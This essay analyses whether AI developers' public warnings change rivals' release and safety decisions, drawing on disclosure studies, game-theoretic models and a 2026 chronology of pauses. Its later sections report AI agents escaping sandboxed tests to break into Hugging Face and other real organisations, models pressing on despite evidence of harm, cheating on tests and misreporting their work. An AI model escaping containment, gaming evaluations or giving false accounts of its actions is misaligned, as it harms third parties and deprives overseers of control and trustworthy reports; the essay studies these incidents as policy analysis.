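These figures also concern the company whose own product has the flaw, but the argument about AI needs evidence about other companies. Software can provide some, because many products contain the same borrowed code. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and measured how long each vendor took to release a patch. They separated the influence of direct rivals from that of vendors in other markets with the same flaw.

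Arora and colleagues found evidence that both competitors and vendors in other markets affected a vendor's patching. Fear of losing sales is unlikely to explain the influence of vendors in other markets, because a customer who wants a web browser can't switch to a company that makes only databases. A more plausible reason is that the first vendor to release a patch also shows attackers where to look in everyone else's product. If so, a disclosure about one company's software can put pressure on another company whose software has the same fault.

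Companies whose products share a flaw don't always fix it at the same time. *The Attack of the Clones* covers 80 flaws in shared code that each affected two applications. The median gap between the two patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118. Users were also often slow to install the patches. By the time attackers had a working way to exploit a flaw, typically at most 14% of vulnerable computers had been patched.

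The 11 days don't measure how much a warning hastened the second patch, since its developer may have known about the flaw from the beginning. They do give some idea of how quickly developers can respond when the fault is identical and the remedy is known. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers has an advantage here because it can update the model for every user at once, though not for people who have downloaded open weights.

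Frontier models rarely share faults so exactly, though, because laboratories train them separately on different data. If one laboratory warns that its model conceals its reasoning, another learns only that its own model might do the same, and has to run tests to find out. A laboratory that has already run those tests learns nothing new from the warning, and one that hasn't can assume the fault is limited to its rival's model. A developer that confirms its model is misleading its monitors may also not know how to stop it, whereas a programmer can usually correct faulty code.

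A developer may also feel no urgency to act on a warning that a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal. Unlike a published software flaw or a published way around a model's safeguards, such a warning gives attackers nothing to use, so the developer may feel free to leave the problem for the next model.

### Mine safety records that were already public

American mining provides a clean test of whether attention matters when the information isn't new. On 5 April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. It required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in those reports. Most of these owners also had to announce any imminent-danger order from inspectors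 within four business days.

The mine-safety regulator had been publishing the same information on its website since 2000, typically within 24 hours of an inspection. But hardly anybody looked at the website, which in November 2015 was about the 54,500th most visited in the United States. Visitors could also have trouble working out which company ultimately owned a mine, because the listed owner was often a subsidiary or a partner in a joint venture.

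Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to file the reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. Their difference-in-differences analysis used data from 2002 to 2013, so unlike the face-analysis auditors, they had measurements of both groups from before the change. Mines in the reports had 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries, relative to the other mines. The fall in citations was roughly one per hundred inspection hours.

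The disaster could have been a common cause if it frightened SEC-registered companies more than others. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents in West Virginia but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, and their trends showed no significant differences from 2000 until the middle of 2010. Minor citations, which didn't have to appear in the reports, showed no sign of rising, so inspectors probably weren't going easy on companies by writing up serious violations as minor ones.

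In the published version of the study, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues consider greater awareness of safety problems a likely explanation. Investors and journalists read financial reports, and top executives have to certify them every quarter. Some of the people who newly noticed a mine's safety record may therefore have been the company's own executives.

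Whether a warning changes anything can depend on who notices it. Christensen and colleagues cite research finding that badly governed Russian companies were more likely to reform after the British and American press covered their violations. Coverage of the same violations in the Russian press had no effect, perhaps because only the foreign readers were likely to condemn them. Similarly, an article that worries a frontier developer's largest customers could influence the developer far more than a technical report that worries people who already distrusted the company.

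The mining rule also made it easy for investors to compare companies, because every company reported the same things about its own mines. A system card covers only one developer's model. A customer alarmed by it learns nothing about competing models, and may conclude that they are safer because their developers have admitted less. Similarly, the second face-analysis audit found that companies the first audit hadn't named were still making many errors. So the second premise fails for frontier models if a warning reaches only other researchers, or if it reaches everyone but directs their attention to the company that was honest.

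### What it costs to ignore a warning

Investors also reacted when a mining company filed an announcement of an imminent-danger order. The company's shares fell by 0.41% on average and by 0.20% at the median. Mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such announcements, and funds that promised socially responsible investment reduced them most. According to Christensen and colleagues, investors reacted more strongly to citations that companies announced in these filings than to those that appeared only on the regulator's website.

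As the coal mines in the reports became safer, their output per hour worked fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. For a company worth $10 billion with coal revenue of $1 billion a year, an average announcement of an imminent-danger order would cut its value by $41 million, while the extra labour would cost about $9 million a year. The comparison is rough because the company pays for the labour every year but may go for years without an order, so it is hard to say whether investors' reactions alone made safety worth the cost. Christensen and colleagues suggest that managers may also have felt ashamed.

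A company deciding whether to respond should care only about the losses that it can avoid by changing. Let L be what it will lose if it carries on as before, M what it will lose even if it changes, and C the cost of the change. Changing pays if

L − M > C.

A warning can be very costly to a company and still give it little reason to act. If customers have left for good, L and M are both large but differ little. If customers will stay whatever happens, both are close to zero.

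What a frontier developer gives up by heeding a warning depends heavily on the change requested. A longer system card takes some staff time, but a developer that delays a model can lose its place in the market. In the 2025 CFR interview, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race, and that this had real commercial consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The mining companies gave up less than 1% of their coal revenue, so their example doesn't show that a company would accept a sacrifice nearly as large as Anthropic's.

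L is also harder to predict in AI. Privately held developers have no public share price to fall, and many of their investors had heard for years that the technology might be dangerous before they invested. Customers can punish a developer only if they have a better alternative. If every leading company's model has the fault and stays on sale, a customer who objects has to give up frontier models altogether, which most won't do. The third premise then fails, however many people have read the warning.

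This makes researchers important, since they can refuse to work for a company even when customers keep buying from it, which is a point in favour of Amodei's recruiting mechanism. But the threat has to be credible, and a company that thinks it can hire someone nearly as good has little reason to fear a refusal.

### Clean kitchens and good grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began to introduce letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed in their windows. The policy became a standard example of disclosure that works, largely because of one study, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). It found that inspection scores rose, that diners became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. According to Jin and Leslie, the fall couldn't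 be fully explained by diners switching to cleaner restaurants, which suggested that kitchens had also become cleaner.

The scores alone would have been poor evidence that restaurants had become cleaner. Christensen and colleagues, who worried about lenient inspectors in their own study, note Jin and Leslie's finding that inspectors were more likely to give scores just above a threshold once they knew customers would see the grades. A restaurant could therefore go from a B to an A because its inspector was generous, even if its kitchen was no cleaner. Hospital admissions were much better evidence because inspectors had no control over them.

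Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined those admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. With more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, they could not confirm the 20% effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. When they applied the same method to other southern Californian counties, they found the same apparent benefit, even though none of those counties had changed its grading.

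An outbreak can produce this result. Suppose a county and a comparison region each normally have 100 admissions a year. An outbreak raises the county's admissions to 125 but doesn't reach the comparison region. The county then introduces grades, the outbreak ends, and admissions return to 100. Difference in differences would attribute the whole 20% fall to the grades, because admissions in the comparison region didn't change.

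Kitchens in Los Angeles may still have become cleaner, but the best evidence that they did is no longer reliable. Anyone studying AI warnings could make the same mistake, because people tend to issue warnings when things have gone unusually badly. If a laboratory's models cause several incidents in one month, somebody publishes a warning, and incidents return to their usual level the next month, the warning will look effective even if the laboratory changed nothing.

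The better evidence for the fourth premise comes from the mines. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the rule, so a misleading starting point is much less likely. Unless managers also became more reluctant to report injuries, a 13% fall means that someone at the mines changed what they did. Face-analysis software improved by more, but the companies that made it were responding to measurements of their own products.

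Frontier developers have shown that they can copy one another's promises. Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, and Anthropic committed to this. Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right." Altman's promise matched Amodei's so closely, and followed it so quickly, that the essay very probably prompted it.

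According to thezvi, the companies have since let evaluators in, which he welcomes, but apparently without the full access they promised. He attributes this largely to the expense and annoyance of protecting their intellectual property. Even full access would only help outsiders find faults in a model, which the developer would still have to fix.

A developer can also improve its published results without making its model much safer. It can train the model to pass the test that a warning mentioned and leave similar faults alone. The model might also pass only because it detects that it is being tested. In either case the fourth premise fails, although to outsiders the warning would appear to have worked. With restaurants, researchers could count the people in hospital. Many of the dangers that AI companies warn about have no comparable routine measure, so even a developer that had fixed the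 problem could find it hard to prove.

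## The argument that warnings alone do not change release decisions

A developer can fully believe a warning and still release its model. If it waits and its rivals don't, it loses customers and revenue, and the public gets a similarly dangerous model anyway. People who make this argument usually conclude that developers will hold models back only if a constraint, such as a law, applies to every serious competitor at once.

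Amodei accepts much of this. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient because a single company that ignores safety standards could put the public at risk even if most others follow them. But warnings could still affect releases even if they are insufficient.

### What it costs to wait

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and releasing it is worth 100 to the company. Waiting is worth 70 if its rivals also wait and 40 if they don't. Without a warning, the company releases, since 100 is more than either. Then a warning convinces the company that releasing carries an expected loss, D, that waiting would avoid. The loss might come from lawsuits, departing customers or the executives' own guilt. Releasing is now worth 100 − D.

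| Expected loss (D) | Value of releasing | Best choice if rivals wait | Best choice if rivals release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Release | Release |
| 10 | 90 | Release | Release |
| 45 | 55 | Wait | Release |
| 70 | 30 | Wait | Wait |

A loss of 10 changes nothing. A loss above 60 makes waiting best whatever the rivals do, so a frightening enough warning can work without any law. Between 30 and 60, the developer should wait only if its rivals will, and it usually has to guess. If it thinks they will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 40 + 30p on average, which beats releasing when

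p > (60 − D) / 30.

With a D of 35, the developer has to be more than 83% sure that its rivals will wait before it heeds the warning. With a D of 45, it needs to be only 50% sure. A developer that is 60% sure would therefore ignore the first warning and heed the second. It would also heed the first if something other than a warning, such as a credible promise from its rivals, made it 85% sure.

The example understates the case for waiting in one respect, because it treats waiting as all or nothing. If waiting a tenth as long means giving up a tenth as much, the developer gives up 3 or 6 instead of 30 or 60. An expected loss of 10 is then enough to justify the wait, provided the developer can fix the fault in that time. We should therefore expect warnings to lead to short delays for repairs much more often than to long ones.

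D includes only what the developer would lose or care about. If a release does 500 worth of damage to strangers and the company is fined 10, D is 10, unless the executives care about the strangers.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly in October 2026, is fairly good evidence that waiting is expensive. The company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than competitors' models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the filing's main risks the possibility that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures.

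These passages show that the company expected investors to care about the cost, but we can't judge its size from them because lawyers put nearly everything that could go wrong into a prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

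### When a warning makes rivals hurry

Warnings could even make developers more reckless about releases. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a theoretical reason. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, which is also what every other team gets in that case. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

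Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will let the leader win only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions only up to Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of a safe outcome is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance falls to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities and their own, because a team must know how close the race is to cut its precautions accordingly.

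Many warnings about AI also reveal what models can do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and that testers had found difficult or impossible to control. A competitor could take this as a reason for caution, or conclude that it was further behind than it had thought.

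But the teams in the model already know how dangerous carelessness is, so they can learn only who is ahead. A real warning may reveal a danger that rivals had underestimated. It might also persuade them that an accident would be much worse than coming second, which in the model means a lower e. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while the lead was 0.1, the chance of a safe outcome would return to 40%. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, whereas frontier developers have so far overtaken one another every few months, and those overtaken have kept selling their models. The pressure to race is probably weaker than the model implies, at least until someone builds an AI that can improve itself without help.

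A warning could spur rivals on, which is a reason to be careful about what it contains. A developer can describe a fault and the test used to find it without disclosing how far ahead its model is.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

For losses between 30 and 60 in the example, developers need some assurance about one another. Safety frameworks provide less assurance than they could, because some let a developer loosen its requirements when a rival misbehaves. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

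In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its remaining commitment to delay applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. At most one company can have such a lead, and in a close race none does. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

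In *Same Song, New Ticker*, published by Tech Trenches in June, an anonymous developer dismissed Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did too. He wrote that the pledge "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down.

That seems too harsh as a general rule. When each developer would wait if it trusted the others to wait, they need a promise of the form "I will wait if you will." They are also more likely to keep that promise than one to wait alone whatever the consequences. But one of them has to go first, and competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law.

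Both problems came up in September 2026, after OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new Opus-level or Mythos-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own top models or another developer caught up sooner. He asked Anthropic to do this without announcing it because of the legal concerns, but OpenAI could hardly rely on a promise that Anthropic had never made in public.

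One answer is to wait first and hope that others follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. In terms of the example, he would accept the lower payoff for a while to raise China's estimate of p.

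A court could also force a developer to wait before releasing a model. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He cited OpenAI's own warnings in his motion, arguing that the company had conceded that its service posed an existential risk and had in effect asked the government to restrain it. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." An order against OpenAI alone would make it wait while its rivals released their models. Cases like this also give developers a reason to warn less, because their warnings can be used as evidence against them.

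### Marketing and regulatory capture

If developers issue warnings to sell products or shape laws, we shouldn't expect them to act on those warnings. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, in this case by encouraging rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

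Amodei wants government testing, evaluators inside companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to his November essay, reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, repeated the charge that these rules would let incumbents "close the club behind them". Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford to comply far more easily than a lab still trying to reach the frontier.

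The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though, so most startups would be exempt. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is better evidence for the critics. Politico reported on it in October, six weeks before the essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and testing.

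Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches trusts the private draft more than the public essay as a guide to what Anthropic wants. I would too, if the company had not changed the draft after people objected.

The charge that warnings are marketing relies mostly on timing. Tech Trenches lists warnings published close to commercial events. In June, an Anthropic co-founder published an essay on self-improving AI three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Quartz also wrote that an earlier Amodei essay about AI's dangers read partly as "a positioning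 statement".

Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the dates. The pattern would also often occur by chance. If a company launches a product or raises money once every 30 days, about two-thirds of all days fall within ten days of a launch or funding round.

Share prices don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay in training, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI's website. Investors weren't alarmed, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced index funds to buy, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay a month earlier. On 24 November, when Mills reported the employees' fears, the shares fell below their initial price in early trading, IBTimes UK notes. The fall doesn't look like the result of successful advertising, though other AI shares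 had also been falling that month.

Even a warning that began as marketing can affect releases if customers or courts take it seriously. But the charge that warnings are marketing does explain why a rival might discount them. A rival that believes Anthropic exaggerates danger to attract investors will assign a smaller D to whatever Anthropic reports, including the dangers that are real.

### Checking that a developer has waited

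Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they usually can't see whether it has postponed training one. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next model or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin training. Tech Trenches still believes that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

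Anthropic's new 14-day rule is even harder to check. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

This weakens any effect one developer's restraint might have on another. A rival that can't tell whether Anthropic is waiting has no reason to raise its estimate of p. It may even read a gap between releases as a sign of haste, since a company can withhold its best model from the public while using it to build the next. According to Mills, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping frontier models for internal use only.

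Amodei's most sweeping promise is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. According to Thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice if this were true, or why it would then stop. Outsiders can't observe a company's beliefs, so they would have trouble telling whether the condition had been met.

Restraint is partly visible to outsiders, though. Anthropic allowed METR to review internal data and interview staff between August and October. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

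If the estimate is right and progress that once took a year now takes six months, a six-week delay would extend that to about seven and a half months. Anthropic would still be moving considerably faster than it was a year ago, even on the pessimistic assumption that all its progress stopped during the delay.

### The 2023 letter

The first famous call to slow down AI development achieved almost none of its aims. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and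 Stuart Russell.

No leading laboratory announced the pause that the letter called for. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

In April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI probably wasn't ready to train the model. Altman criticised the letter as lacking technical detail and never said that it had changed OpenAI's plans. A count of the laboratories that trained a successor to GPT-4 that spring could therefore mistake OpenAI's delay for an effect of the letter.

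Competition explains the letter's failure well. The letter gave developers no way to check on one another and set no penalty for continuing. It also asked for a long wait, which would hurt a developer more than a short one, and it mostly warned about future systems rather than a fault that any company could fix in six months.

### Who slowed down in 2026

Calls to slow down were much harder to dismiss by the second half of 2026, because the companies themselves were making them. The employees' letter came in July, and Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman stated publicly that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked other frontier laboratories to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

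The companies' actions were more mixed.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Google | Introduced Gemini 4 Argon |
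| 26 October | Anthropic | Disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay in pre-training until January and a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

OpenAI's August pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the pause covered the reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards) that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

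The September pause came after an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

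Besides leaving computers idle, Anthropic's delay involved reassigning staff and fixing security issues. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley noted that the company was moving researchers from capabilities to safety. According to Mathur, it had already moved dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, but a larger share of its researchers. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

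Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic had released its latest Fable and Mythos models three weeks before announcing the pause in general releases, so it had new products to sell in the meantime. Scripps News reported that Amodei called the delays "costly", but also that the company had continued to update its best models.

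Google hardly seems to have slowed down. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced Argon, the first of them. Google had initially restricted access to Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, advertised Neon as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei now wants the law to slow recursive self-improvement down.

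Google was also gaining on its rivals. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports in *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* that Google's comparison gave Neon 61 points on a widely used index of model performance, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The comparison also shows that OpenAI was releasing new models again within two months of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

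Google must have begun training these models well before OpenAI scrapped its own, and might have released them on the same dates anyway, so we can't infer that it was taking advantage of the others' caution. But the competition argument depends only on developers expecting somebody to continue, and after that autumn they had good reason to expect that Google would.

Anthropic announced its pause twelve days after Google released Neon, so these events don't fit the strongest form of the argument, that no developer will wait while a rival is releasing. Developers did accept delays, but mostly short ones to make a particular repair. This is what we would expect from the example when a developer loses more by waiting longer.

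### Their own findings or somebody else's warning

OpenAI mostly responded to what it learned about its own models. It paused training after its own agents misbehaved, and it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. The public learned of the model's faults along with the decision, so a public warning about them can't have caused it. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he was right, the release was worth less to OpenAI than the headlines suggested, and so the company gave up less by cancelling it.

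The July letter is the warning most likely to have influenced these decisions, and Fortune partly credited it for the pauses. Many of the employees who signed it knew a good deal about the models. But the companies' own incidents could explain the pauses without it. The letter may have made the pauses somewhat longer, or easier for managers to defend internally.

Anthropic's reasons are harder to separate. In its prospectus, the company said the delay it disclosed was to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. Tech Trenches treats the two delays as one, and their similar length and timing make this very likely. If so, part of the delay protected the company's most valuable property, which it would have wanted to protect even with no interest in safety. In his essay, Amodei gave a second reason, improving the model's alignment.

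Anthropic may still have been influenced by OpenAI's troubles or by the general alarm of that summer, since Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay seems to be only about his own company. In another case, Anthropic did respond directly to its own failures. NDTV reports that it suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after its models broke out of test environments.

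The staff warnings that Mills reported on 24 November came too late to have caused the delay in pre-training, because the prospectus had disclosed a delay four weeks earlier. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned that delay in replying to her, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had already adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Some of Mills's sources thought companies should go much further and stop training new models entirely. They worried that models trained with rewards learn to cheat on their tests. Others thought such problems could be solved.

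Anthropic announced its pause in general releases six days after the Axios story, but it may have decided on the pause before the story appeared. It said it was pausing because it needed to become better at detecting misuse. The timing is also consistent with a response to the warning, especially since members of Congress had reacted to it. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

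The employees had presumably raised their concerns with managers before they spoke to a reporter. Those conversations could have led to the delay and the new requirements even though the published warning didn't.

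## Incident reports that led other laboratories to check their own systems

In July 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. This is the clearest known case of one frontier developer's disclosure changing what another did. The companies published enough dates to reconstruct most of the events day by day.

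### An attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had taken many thousands of separate actions over a weekend. The company didn't know which model the agents were using, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

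On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so neither guess was right. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be almost entirely cut off from the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

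It is less clear whether Hugging Face's report prompted OpenAI's. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff didn't realise their models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. Both accounts could be true if the security team had noticed something odd on its own network without knowing where it led. If the newspaper is right, Hugging Face's report was the first warning in the chain, and it alerted OpenAI even though Hugging Face didn't know whom it was warning.

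### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It looked for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

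In each incident, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a start-up that tests the security of AI models for several laboratories.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

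Only Anthropic can say why it began the review, but its explanation is hard to doubt. It had previously run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from such tests, and gave no sign that it had planned to search the rest. It began the review a week after Hugging Face reported the attack, once OpenAI had revealed that the attack came from a test. Without that disclosure, Anthropic would have known that somebody's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it would have had much less reason to check its own evaluations.

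Anthropic listed several ways in which its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's, but it also had to admit that it had missed break-ins for months. That admission reflected badly on the company, so the disclosure was a poor way to gain credit for responding to a rival.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records. It found the incident in August, partly because it was assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, in another set of tests that had been connected to the internet.

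Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training, about 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The assessment appeared on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

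An AI reviewing other versions of itself could miss something, so the figure of four needs outside confirmation. METR agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. It was allowed to read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and to speak with staff about confidential matters.

By September, Anthropic no longer treated the incidents as mostly a configuration problem. It thought it had been too quick to believe the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, changing the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned with bias and pursued their task recklessly.

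The July report gave other developers good reason to check their test environments, but only the September assessment gave them a clear reason to check whether their models would behave the same way.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that internal and external cyber evaluations were running again. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused pending review or a better monitoring tool.

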